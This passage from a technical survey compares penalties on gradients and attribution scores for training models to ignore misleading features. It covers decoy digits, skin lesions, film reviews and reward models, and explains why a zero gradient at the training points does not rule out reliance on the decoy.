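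### Finding alternatives without masks

For cases where nobody knows which features are misleading, Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called "find-another-explanation". They first train a model with no mask. For each training example, they then mark the features to which this model is most sensitive, meaning those whose gradient is at least two thirds as large as the largest one. They train a second model with a penalty on the marked features, add the features to which it is most sensitive to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the gradients stop changing. This produces a series of models that make similar predictions for different reasons, and an expert picks the one whose reasons make sense.

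On the colour images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third did no better than chance, which is the correct result because the data contained only two rules. On the decoy digits, the second model already matched the accuracy on the original digits, although nobody had pointed out the squares. By the last round, some models were using the squares again, perhaps because the mask by then covered much of the digits as well.

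The procedure can fail on very simple data. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives the example of two features that are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either feature would be enough to separate the classes, but the first model uses both, so both go into the mask and the second model has no alternative. The procedure would fail in the same way on the two-weight example, since its weights are equal without a penalty.

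Ross's solution is to train the models at the same time and penalise the similarity of their gradients. For gradients $v$ and $w$, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them, $(v\cdot w)^2/(\|v\|^2\|w\|^2)$, which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. In his example, this produced one model that used the first feature and one that used the second.

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, also derive the mask from the model itself, but within a single training run. Their method finds the quarter of tokens in each text with the highest attribution scores and penalises those scores. They trained a RoBERTa language model to recognise positive and negative reviews and tested it on tweets. The gap in F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between reviews and tweets was 0.244, compared with 0.261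 with randomly chosen tokens. On tweets, the method did about as well as three established methods that use no attribution. Training took two to three times as long as usual, partly because the full method also runs the model on altered texts.

The modest gain isn't surprising, because the tokens that matter most to a sentiment classifier should include words like "terrible", which are evidence of sentiment. Ross and colleagues have an expert separate these from misleading tokens, whereas the automatic version penalises both.

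### Applying the penalty to text

Words can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Ross and colleagues avoided this problem in their text experiment by representing each document as a list of 5,000 word weights, based on how often each word occurred. The gradient then showed the effect of a word becoming slightly more frequent, even for words that weren't in the document.

A modern language model instead converts each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and computes everything from those. The penalty therefore uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The mask picks out whole tokens, and the size of the gradient over all the numbers in a token's embedding measures the model's sensitivity to that token. Only tokens that are present have a gradient, so the penalty doesn't cover the effect of adding a token. A small step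 away from a token's embedding also usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token, so the gradient describes how the model responds to inputs it will never receive.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) applied the 2017 penalty to BERT, a 2018 language model, in a text version of the decoy test. They put "spielberg" at the start of every positive IMDB film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In each test review, they inserted one of the two names, chosen at random, at a random position. The penalty covered the tokens they had identified as misleading.

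Without a penalty, BERT's accuracy was 50.0% on average and 0.1% in the worst group of reviews, as expected from a model that relied only on the name. With the 2017 penalty, average accuracy rose to 71.4% and worst-group accuracy to 64.7%, although worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs. The penalty did not recover all the lost accuracy, since the researchers' own variant, which also penalises the gradient after swapping the marked words for others, reached 86.8% on average.

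*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) used a gradient penalty on a more natural task, detecting abuse in Chinese social media posts. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the abusive passages, with hints from an ordinary classifier's gradients. Li and colleagues then trained the classifier to have small gradients on the harmless tokens and, contrary to the advice of Ross and colleagues, large ones on the abusive tokens. They required each abusive token's gradient to exceed that of each harmless token in the same post by a margin, so that they didn't have to specify how large the gradients should be.

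The gradient term evidently changed which parts of a post the model was sensitive to much more than it changed the model's decisions. Adding the term raised the F1 score for finding abusive passages from 65.2% to 77.9%, but raised accuracy at deciding whether a post was abusive only from 83.2% to 83.8%.

Li and colleagues also hid the passages to which the trained model was most sensitive. This lowered its confidence that a post was abusive more than the same test lowered an ordinary classifier's. Hiding the same number of random tokens didn't lower the trained model's confidence on average. These results are better evidence of reliance than the gradients alone. However, the trained model's passages also contain more of the abusive text than the ordinary classifier's, and hiding more of the abuse would lower any competent classifier's confidence.

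Li and colleagues found no clear gain when they applied the full method to language models with 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the same dataset fell from 83.0% to 82.2% for Llama 3.1 and rose from 82.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3. They suspect this is because they updated only a tiny share of the weights, which may be too small to reshape the gradients. Developers usually build reward models from language models of this kind, so this result probably matters more for preference training than the results for smaller models.

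### The premises of the method

The method assumes that the masks are correct. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty over deleting the marked features because they expected some mistakes. Ghitu and colleagues tested several kinds of mistake with their own variant of the penalty. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also covered the evidence. Shifted masks also did harm, while masks that were too small had little effect. They conclude that a few accurate masks are better than many poor ones.

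Their test on photographs of skin lesions shows how the penalty can fail on messier data. About half of the harmless lesions in this dataset appear next to a coloured patch, which a network can use as a sign that there is no cancer. The 2017 penalty raised accuracy in the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalised network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. A low gradient on the masked region is therefore a poor sign of success unless the gradient on the evidence stays high.

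The second premise is that someone can locate the wrong feature in the input. This holds for the grey squares even though they move from corner to corner, because each image can have its own mask, but it does not hold for the length of a response.

The third premise is that sensitivity at the training examples represents reliance in general. Ross and colleagues argue that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour, provided the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. They do in the two-weight example, because the model is linear and its gradient is the same everywhere. Flipping the decoy from 1 to −1 changes the prediction by exactly $2w_2$, so a small gradient guarantees a small effect. This guarantee does not hold for a neural network, whose output can be flat around every training example and still change sharply between them.

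## Why a zero gradient can coexist with full reliance

A gradient penalty measures a model's sensitivity only at the training examples, whereas developers want to know how the model behaves on every input. Write $x$ for the masked features of an input, $c$ for everything else in it, and $f(x,c)$ for the model's output. Two properties are easy to confuse:

- **Local insensitivity:** $\partial f/\partial x = 0$ at every training example.
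- **Global invariance:** $f(x,c)=f(x',c)$ for any two values $x$ and $x'$ that the masked features could take.

If a model's output stays the same whatever value a feature takes (global invariance), its gradient with respect to that feature is zero (local insensitivity). The reverse doesn't hold, because the gradient can be zero at one input while a larger change to the feature still changes the output. For preference hacking, the test of reliance is whether changing a feature changes the output, so only global invariance rules reliance out.

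### A decoy with two flat spots

Suppose a decoy takes only the values 0 and 1 in training and always equals the target. The model computes $f(x)=3x^2-2x^3$, whose derivative is $f'(x)=6x(1-x)$.

| Decoy $x$ | Output $f(x)$ | Gradient $f'(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This model fits the training data perfectly and uses only the decoy. Its gradient is zero at both training values, so the penalty is zero. Apart from weight decay, nothing in training pushes the model to change. Yet changing the decoy from 0 to 1 moves the output across its full range.

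The whole rise happens between the training values. The change in output is the integral of the gradient over the path, $f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(x)\,dx=1$, and the values at the two endpoints contribute nothing to an integral. (Path-based attribution methods add up gradients along the way for this reason.)

The straight line $f(x)=x$ fits the data equally well and relies on the decoy just as heavily, but its gradient is 1 everywhere, so it incurs the penalty. A flexible network can therefore lower the penalty either by switching to the evidence or by still using the decoy but flattening its output around the training examples. The linear model with two weights in the previous section could only switch to the evidence.

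Flattening is possible but not certain. The grey squares in Decoy MNIST took only ten shades in training, so a network could in principle have been flat at all ten while still relying on the squares, but the penalty worked.

### Words as isolated points

The problem is more serious for text, because text can only change by jumping from one token to another, and no training example constrains the output between two tokens' embeddings. For example, the gradient at "spielberg" in a film review may not predict the effect of replacing it with "jonah".

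Language models also contain components with flat regions like those of the cubic. Attention turns scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0 and 1. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used gradients to estimate how much a model's internal components affect its output. The estimates missed many components with large true effects, often because the attention was in a flat region. Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only for the later steps, removed many of these misses. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can also nearly vanish when several attended positions have similar effects, because attending more to one means attending less to the others.

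Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors by comparing gradient estimates with true effects in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They replaced one token in the prompt, transferred one component's resulting activation into the original run, and measured the change in output. On factual questions with a random replacement token, the average error for the five most important components was 42–69% of the range of true effects. In a different task, where they swapped one name for another, it was 15–22%. These figures are for internal components, not the tokens themselves, but they show how poorly a gradient at one point can predict the effect of a real substitution.

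Developers nevertheless apply this approximation to reward models. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the change in reward when a padding token takes its place. Computing this exactly takes one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate it from a single backward pass:

$$\mathcal I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

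where $R$ is the reward, $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding token's. For the cubic, the same formula estimates the effect of replacing 1 with 0 as $f'(1)\cdot(1-0)=0$, when the true effect is 1.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores can be noisy or imprecise, and use them only to adjust a reward that every token in a reasoning step receives anyway. With the step rewards and these adjustments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.8% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% when only the final answer was rewarded. Some of that gain may come from the step rewards. A constraint on reliance would depend much more heavily on such estimates, because training will push the estimate towards zero whether or not the actual effect shrinks.

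### Smoothness as the missing assumption

A zero gradient at the training examples does limit reliance if the model is smooth enough. In the example with one decoy, suppose the gradient is zero at 0 and at 1, and the curvature $|f''|$ is at most $K$. The output rises furthest if the slope increases up to the midpoint and then decreases, both as fast as possible. Each half contributes $K/8$, so the decoy can change the output by at most $K/4$. The cubic's curvature reaches 6, so this limit is 1.5, which allows the cubic's change of 1. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, the curvature would have to be at most 0.4.

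Developers usually can't limit only how sharply the model can respond to the decoy. Weight decay smooths the whole network, so it also limits how sharply the model can respond to the evidence.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, make this argument for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a probability distribution over functions. Its length scale determines how far an input has to move before the output can change much. They consider two inputs, the second of which is a decoy, and fit the function to the training targets plus the information that the gradient for the decoy is zero at every training example. The inverse squared length scales have a prior distribution with mean $a/b$. Theorem 1 then gives

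$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "of the order of". Making the right-hand side small requires a small $a/b$, which means long length scales and very smooth functions.

Taken literally, the inequality can't hold in general. Reversing the sign of every target reverses the sign of the fitted function, so a decoy that raised the output by some minimum amount would then lower it. The theorem is more convincing as a claim that the size of the decoy's remaining effect shrinks as the function gets smoother.

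Heo and colleagues also analyse a two-layer ReLU network whose gradients with respect to the masked features are exactly zero at the training examples. The effect of changing those features is then on the order of the size of the change times the sum of the squared weights, so weight decay limits it. They illustrate this with a small network that separates two classes of points in a plane and should ignore the vertical coordinate. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved elsewhere. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

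### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the masked features during training and require the model to give the same correct answer. The loss is

$$\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}$$

where $x_n$ is now the whole input, $\ell$ is the task loss, $m_n$ is the mask, and $\kappa$ is the most that any masked feature may change. With $\kappa=1$, the cubic model no longer fits. For the example at 0, the perturbation can raise the decoy to 1, where the output is 1 but the correct answer is still 0.

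Finding the true maximum is too hard in a large network, so they compare three substitutes:

- The averaged variant adds random noise to the masked features and averages the loss over several draws.
- The adversarial variant searches for the most damaging change by taking seven gradient steps that increase the loss. It can miss the worst case.
- The certified variant gives each masked feature an interval from $x-\kappa$ to $x+\kappa$ and calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain every possible output. The loss then assumes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. This covers the worst case but usually overstates it.

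The size of the noise determines which function's error increases more. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error of the straight line $f(x)=x$, but only about 0.003 to that of the cubic. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the line's error and 2.6 to the cubic's.

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) adds noise to whichever dimensions of a model's internal representation correlate most with the label. It proves that small noise of this kind is approximately equivalent to penalizing the gradient and the curvature. The curvature penalty is weighted by how sensitive the loss is to the model's output, so it shrinks as the model fits the data. Both penalties are zero at the cubic's training points, which is why small noise has so little effect there. To do more than a gradient penalty, the noise has to be comparable in size to the distance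 between real values of the decoy.

Theorem 2 of Heo and colleagues bounds the effect of the decoy after training on altered inputs:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\le 2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along the decoy from any input to a training example, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. The important term is $C$, the greatest distance along the decoy from any input to an input where training has made the loss small. A developer can reduce $C$ by training on more of the decoy's possible values, without smoothing the whole function. If the loss is small everywhere, $C$ is zero. Making the loss small everywhere is the difficult part, and the theorem doesn't show that training will achieve it.

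It gets harder when there are many irrelevant features. In Proposition 1, $D$ decoys each equal the target exactly, and the only relevant feature equals the target plus noise with variance $1/K$. The averaged variant adds independent noise with variance 1 to each decoy. The best linear model then weights each feature by its precision, the inverse of its noise variance:

$$w_{\text{decoy}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each},\qquad w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{D+K}$$

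With $K=10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the weight when there is one decoy but 9% when there are 100, because the model can average the decoys and the noise largely cancels out. The same applies to an image in which hundreds of pixels reveal the answer. The proof covers only the averaged variant. A true worst-case search would shift all the decoys in the same direction, which averaging can't cancel, but finding the worst case becomes harder as the number of features grows.

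Heo and colleagues tested the methods on four image datasets, and ran every variant on three of them. In their version of the decoy digits, half of each image revealed the answer. The plant photographs showed healthy and diseased leaves on a misleading background, and the skin lesion images were the ones with coloured patches described earlier. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over three runs.

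| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Averaged | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Certified | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Adversarial and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Certified and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

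Random noise helped on the plants but not on the skin lesions. The adversarial and certified variants did better than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, though the certified variant was only slightly better on the digits. On the digits, combining either variant with the gradient penalty nearly doubled worst-group accuracy.

The gradients on the digits suggest why. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was 26% of the gradient on the digit. After certified training, the decoy gradient was 6.7, almost 3,000 times larger, but only 5% of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had made the network insensitive to everything, including the digit. Ranking the two networks by the absolute size of the decoy gradient would therefore have put them in the wrong order for relative sensitivity to the decoy.

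The researchers also painted over the coloured patches on harmless skin lesions with the average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the adversarial variant and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the certified one. Adding the gradient penalty to the certified variant made little difference, with accuracy falling to 82.5%. The results varied widely between runs, but even the certified networks apparently relied on the patch, which is possible because minimising an upper bound on the loss does not bring that bound to zero.

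Training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on this dataset, the certified variant took 2.2 times as long, and the adversarial variant took 4.9 times as long. Heo and colleagues recommend the certified variant only for networks with fewer than about four layers, because its intervals become too wide in larger ones.

### Penalising the steepest nearby gradient

The gradient penalty can also be strengthened directly. Ghitu and colleagues, who include two of Heo's co-authors, penalise the largest masked gradient anywhere in a ball around each training example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss is

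$$\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n+m_n\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

For the cubic, a ball of radius 0.1 around the training point at 0 contains $x=0.1$, where the gradient is 0.54. The penalty is therefore at least 0.54, whereas the original penalty was zero.

If the masked gradient is at most $\delta^*$ throughout the ball, changing the masked features within the ball moves the output by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon/2)$, by assuming that a small gradient implies small curvature. That doesn't always hold, since a function can have shallow but very rapid ripples. The first bound doesn't need the assumption.

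The guarantee still holds only inside the ball. With a radius of 0.1, a model's output could be flat within 0.1 of each training value and change only between those regions, so the penalty would again be zero. With a radius of 0.5, the balls around 0 and 1 meet, and a small gradient in both guarantees that the decoy has little effect. As with noise, the radius has to match the changes that can happen.

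Computing the exact maximum is again infeasible, so Ghitu and colleagues use three approximations. Rand-R4 samples random points in the ball and keeps the largest value it finds. Adv-R4 uses gradient ascent to search for a large value. Both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 calculates intervals through the forward and backward passes to get an upper bound, which is usually higher than the true maximum.

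For images, the formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, not how large it is. This makes no difference for the cubic, because its gradient is zero at the training examples. But the straight line $f(x)=x$ has the same gradient everywhere, so these formulas alone would not penalize it, even though it relies fully on the decoy. Including the original penalty in the loss as well would avoid this.

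The table compares worst-group accuracy on their datasets. "Decoy skin" has medical images with an added coloured square, and the film reviews have "spielberg" or "jonah" added. The decoy digits have small corner squares, which makes them easier than Heo and colleagues' version.

| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy skin | Skin lesions | Plant leaves | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
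| Certified perturbations and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 78.2% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 83.0% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 82.3% | – |

Cert-R4 had the highest accuracy on three of the four image datasets. The ranking is less clear elsewhere. Rand-R4 did best on the skin lesions but poorly on the plants, where its standard deviation across runs was 29 points.

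In a further test on ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured how much noise in the relevant region reduced accuracy compared with noise in the irrelevant region. On a scale where 100 is best, ordinary training scored 48.5, the gradient penalty 51.6 and Adv-R4 68.5. Adv-R4 also matched the 99.1% accuracy of ordinary training, while the gradient penalty lowered it to 95.5%. The noise test is better evidence than a low gradient because it measures what happens when the input changes.

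For text, a ball around an embedding contains few or no other tokens, so Ghitu and colleagues substitute real words. Rand-R4 replaces some of the marked words with others from a list of misleading words. Adv-R4 goes through the marked words in order and, for each one, chooses the replacement with the largest gradient. Both then penalise the gradients at the altered text.

This brings in changes of a realistic size, but it also reopens the gap that the ball was meant to close. If 0 and 1 stand for two words in the cubic example, replacing one with the other moves the input between two points where the gradient is zero. The method still helped considerably on film reviews. However, comparing the model's outputs before and after the swap would detect the reliance directly, without the gradient. Ties and counterfactual pairs use the same comparison.

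Another weakness of gradient explanations is that someone can change them without changing the model's predictions. One open question listed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is how much the explanations can change while the predictions stay the same.

### Masks, weight decay and model size

If local insensitivity carries over to new inputs only in smooth models, weight decay should matter as much as the penalty itself. Ghitu and colleagues found signs of this by accident when they reduced the share of training examples with masks and kept all other settings fixed. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for the methods that used weight decay.

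The researchers then varied both the share of masks and the weight decay. On the decoy digits, the accuracy of the older methods didn't depend on the share of masks, but fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Adv-R4 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Cert-R4, which they had tuned without weight decay, was barely affected by it and failed only when there were no masks. On the decoy skin images, masks mattered somewhat more, but weight decay still had a large effect on the older methods. The researchers suspect that in much earlier work, weight decay either produced most of the benefit or was indispensable. That fits Theorem 1 well, and it means a gain in accuracy after adding a gradient penalty may not come from the masks.

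It also complicates their main results on how many masks are needed. The older methods got worse quickly as masks became scarcer, while Cert-R4 kept its accuracy. But the researchers had reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so weaker smoothing probably caused some of the decline. The result for Cert-R4 is more secure because it used no weight decay. In another test, they removed data and masks together, and Cert-R4 lost less than 10 points of worst-group accuracy on either decoy dataset. They report that R4 can work with masks on only 20% of the training examples.

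Model size is a more serious obstacle. Cert-R4 has no results on ImageNet or the film reviews because its intervals become too wide in large networks. Even in small networks, its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers used a different number of layers from the one they had tuned, although its bounds on the masked gradients stayed close to zero. The largest models they trained with the other two variants were ResNet-18, an image classifier from 2016, and BERT. Reward models often have billions of parameters, and the only variants feasible at that size so far can miss the worst case.

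## Penalties on attribution scores

The gradient penalty fails on the cubic decoy because the output rises between the training points, where the penalty doesn't measure the gradient. One remedy is to search around each training point for a steep gradient. An older one is to add up the gradients along a path between two inputs and penalise the total, which is a kind of attribution score.

### Integrated gradients

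Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function that equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 beyond it. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. The score of feature $i$ is

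$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The score is the feature's average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the change in the feature. With a baseline of 0 and an input of $x=2$, the flat function has a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is $2\times\frac12=1$.

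The scores have a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=f(x)-f(x')$$

By completeness, the cubic decoy's score from 0 to 1 is 1, its full effect. A penalty on this score would therefore act on a model that the gradient penalty does not affect. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) uses such a penalty with lists of identity terms and toxic terms. It sums the scores over each token's embedding to get one score per token.

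### Where the scores cancel

Completeness fixes only the total, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the decoy enters the model through $g(x)=4x(1-x)$, which is 0 at $x=0$ and $x=1$ and reaches 1 at $x=0.5$. Its gradient, $4-8x$, is positive on the first half of the path from 0 to 1 and negative on the second, so the score for the whole path is zero. That score is correct if the decoy only takes the values 0 and 1, because swapping them doesn't change the output. It is wrong if the decoy can also be 0.5, because the output then depends on the decoy.

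With more than one feature, a feature's score can be zero even when changing that feature would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the path. But setting $x_2$ back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. The choice matters for a penalty, because if $x_2$ were the decoy, a penalty on its integrated gradient would be zero even though the model relied on it fully.

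This can't happen if the baseline differs from the input only in the decoy, because completeness then makes the decoy's score equal to the change in the output. But running the model on both inputs and subtracting the outputs gives the same number. Integrated gradients is worth the extra computation only when many features change at once, and in that case its division of credit among them is doubtful.

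### Averaging over baselines

The baseline is also an arbitrary choice. If it is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over baselines drawn from the training data $D$ instead, and call the result expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

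The scores now add up to the output minus its average over the baselines. If the baselines for $g$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is ⅔, so the score at $x=1$ is −⅔ instead of zero. If the baselines come from data containing only 0 and 1, the score is zero again. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. For a reward model, the values that matter include ones a policy will produce later, which the training comparisons may not contain.

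Averaging also reduces the computation needed for training. Sundararajan and colleagues' method needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input, and Erion and colleagues report that penalising integrated gradients had made training up to 30 times slower in earlier work. Erion and colleagues draw one random baseline and one point on the path for each example, which adds one gradient calculation per training step. Over an epoch, every training example serves as a baseline.

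If the penalty squares each estimate, the one-sample shortcut has the useful side effect of penalizing steep gradients anywhere along the path, including those that would cancel in the full score. For $g$, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the estimates are $4-8\alpha$. They average zero, but their squares average 16/3. Averaging many samples before squaring would lose this benefit.

Erion and colleagues use the scores in what they call attribution priors, which add any differentiable function $\Omega$ of the scores to the loss:

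$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big)$$

where $\Phi(\theta,X)$ holds the scores of every feature in every example. They tested three such functions, none of which requires a mask:

- For images, the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. With a weaker penalty that cost less than one percentage point, the gain was modest and a penalty on plain gradients gave a modest gain too.
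- For predicting how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, the penalty is $\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j)^2$, where $\bar\phi_i$ is gene $i$'s average absolute score and $W_{ij}$ measures how closely two genes interact. Predictions improved significantly over ten training runs. They did not improve when the researchers scrambled the gene network, or when they applied the penalty to gradients.
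- For predicting ten-year survival from the records of only 100 patients, the penalty favours giving most of the total score to a few features. Over 200 random samples of patients, it produced more accurate models than the same idea applied to gradients.

The scrambled-network control is particularly convincing. These experiments show that expected gradients can be a better training signal than plain gradients, but none of them is an attempt to remove a known proxy.

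The image experiment also showed that a network can satisfy the penalty without changing its predictions, by shrinking all its scores towards zero until the differences between neighbouring pixels' scores are tiny. Erion and colleagues prevent this by first dividing the scores by their standard deviation. Any penalty on the absolute size of a score has the same weakness.

### Contextual decomposition

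Some proxies are easier to separate from the evidence by looking at groups of features. A digit's colour is visible in any one of its pixels, whereas its shape depends on how the pixels combine. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, use a method called contextual decomposition to penalise one and not the other. For a chosen group $S$ of features, it splits the network's output before the final softmax into two parts:

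$$g(x)=\beta_S(x)+\gamma_S(x)$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the group's contribution and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. The method computes both parts layer by layer as the input passes through the network. A linear layer can act on each part separately, but every other type of layer needs its own rule for dividing the result. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_n\sum_S\big\|\beta_S(x_n)-t_{n,S}\big\|_1$$

where $t_{n,S}$ is the contribution that the group should make, which is zero for a decoy. In the cubic example, the decoy is the only input, so $\beta_S$ is the whole output. At $x=1$ it is 1, where the gradient is 0.

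Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties on the decoy digits and on a version of the digits in which each class had its own colour. In the second test, they applied the contextual decomposition penalty to randomly chosen single pixels and inverted the colours in the test images.

| Penalty | Decoy digits | Coloured digits | Seconds per epoch | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 0.2% | 4.7 | 0.027 GB |
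| Gradient | 99.0% | 0.2% | 11.2 | 0.046 GB |
| Expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% | 17.8 | 0.046 GB |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 31.0% | 17.1 | 0.068 GB |

All three penalties work on the decoy squares, which have a definite location. On the coloured digits, only contextual decomposition did better than chance, and its 31% accuracy is still poor. Expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave every image the same answer, which satisfies the penalty perfectly even though the network has learned nothing.

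In the experiment on skin lesions with coloured patches, the researchers measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.75 with the gradient penalty and 0.89 with the contextual decomposition penalty. The comparison between the two penalties is not quite fair, because memory limits forced the researchers to train the gradient penalty with small batches and little tuning. A more informative comparison is with a model trained without the patched images, which scored 0.88, almost as high as with contextual decomposition.

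For text, they added one particular word to every positive film review and another to every negative one. The penalty raised accuracy on unbiased reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. When "she" appeared only in positive reviews and "he" only in negative ones, accuracy on reviews with these pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%. They did not try the other penalties on text.

Rieger and colleagues say their method, contextual decomposition, takes much less computation than gradient-based ones because it doesn't differentiate a gradient. In their own timings it was slower than the gradient penalty, and the advantage appears only when developers freeze the early layers and train the last few. Erion and colleagues dispute the claim. When they trained all of VGG-16, an image classifier, expected gradients was faster and used less memory. They also point out that contextual decomposition needs a separate forward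 pass for each group of features, so it suits a few groups but not thousands of individual features. For reward models, which are built from attention layers, a bigger obstacle is probably that contextual decomposition needs specific rules for each type of layer. Expected gradients works on any network that has gradients.

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues asked whether a better attribution score is enough by itself. Alongside their own method, they tested the 2017 penalty with a smoothed gradient, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Compared with the plain gradient penalty, worst-group accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the film reviews and 1.6 on the skin lesions, but fell by 2.9 on the plant photographs. These changes are all small compared with the variation between runs. Adv-R4 did better on all three datasets. They did not test integrated gradients, expected gradients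 or contextual decomposition, so their results don't show how those three compare. The results do suggest that choosing the inputs at which a penalty acts matters more than smoothing the score.

### Limits on what a score can reveal

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt these scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees a feature's score for one input and wants to know how the output would change if the feature moved by up to $\delta$. Their result rests on three premises:

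- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, which must include simple piecewise linear ones. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.
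- At least some of the baseline lies outside the range in which the feature moves.

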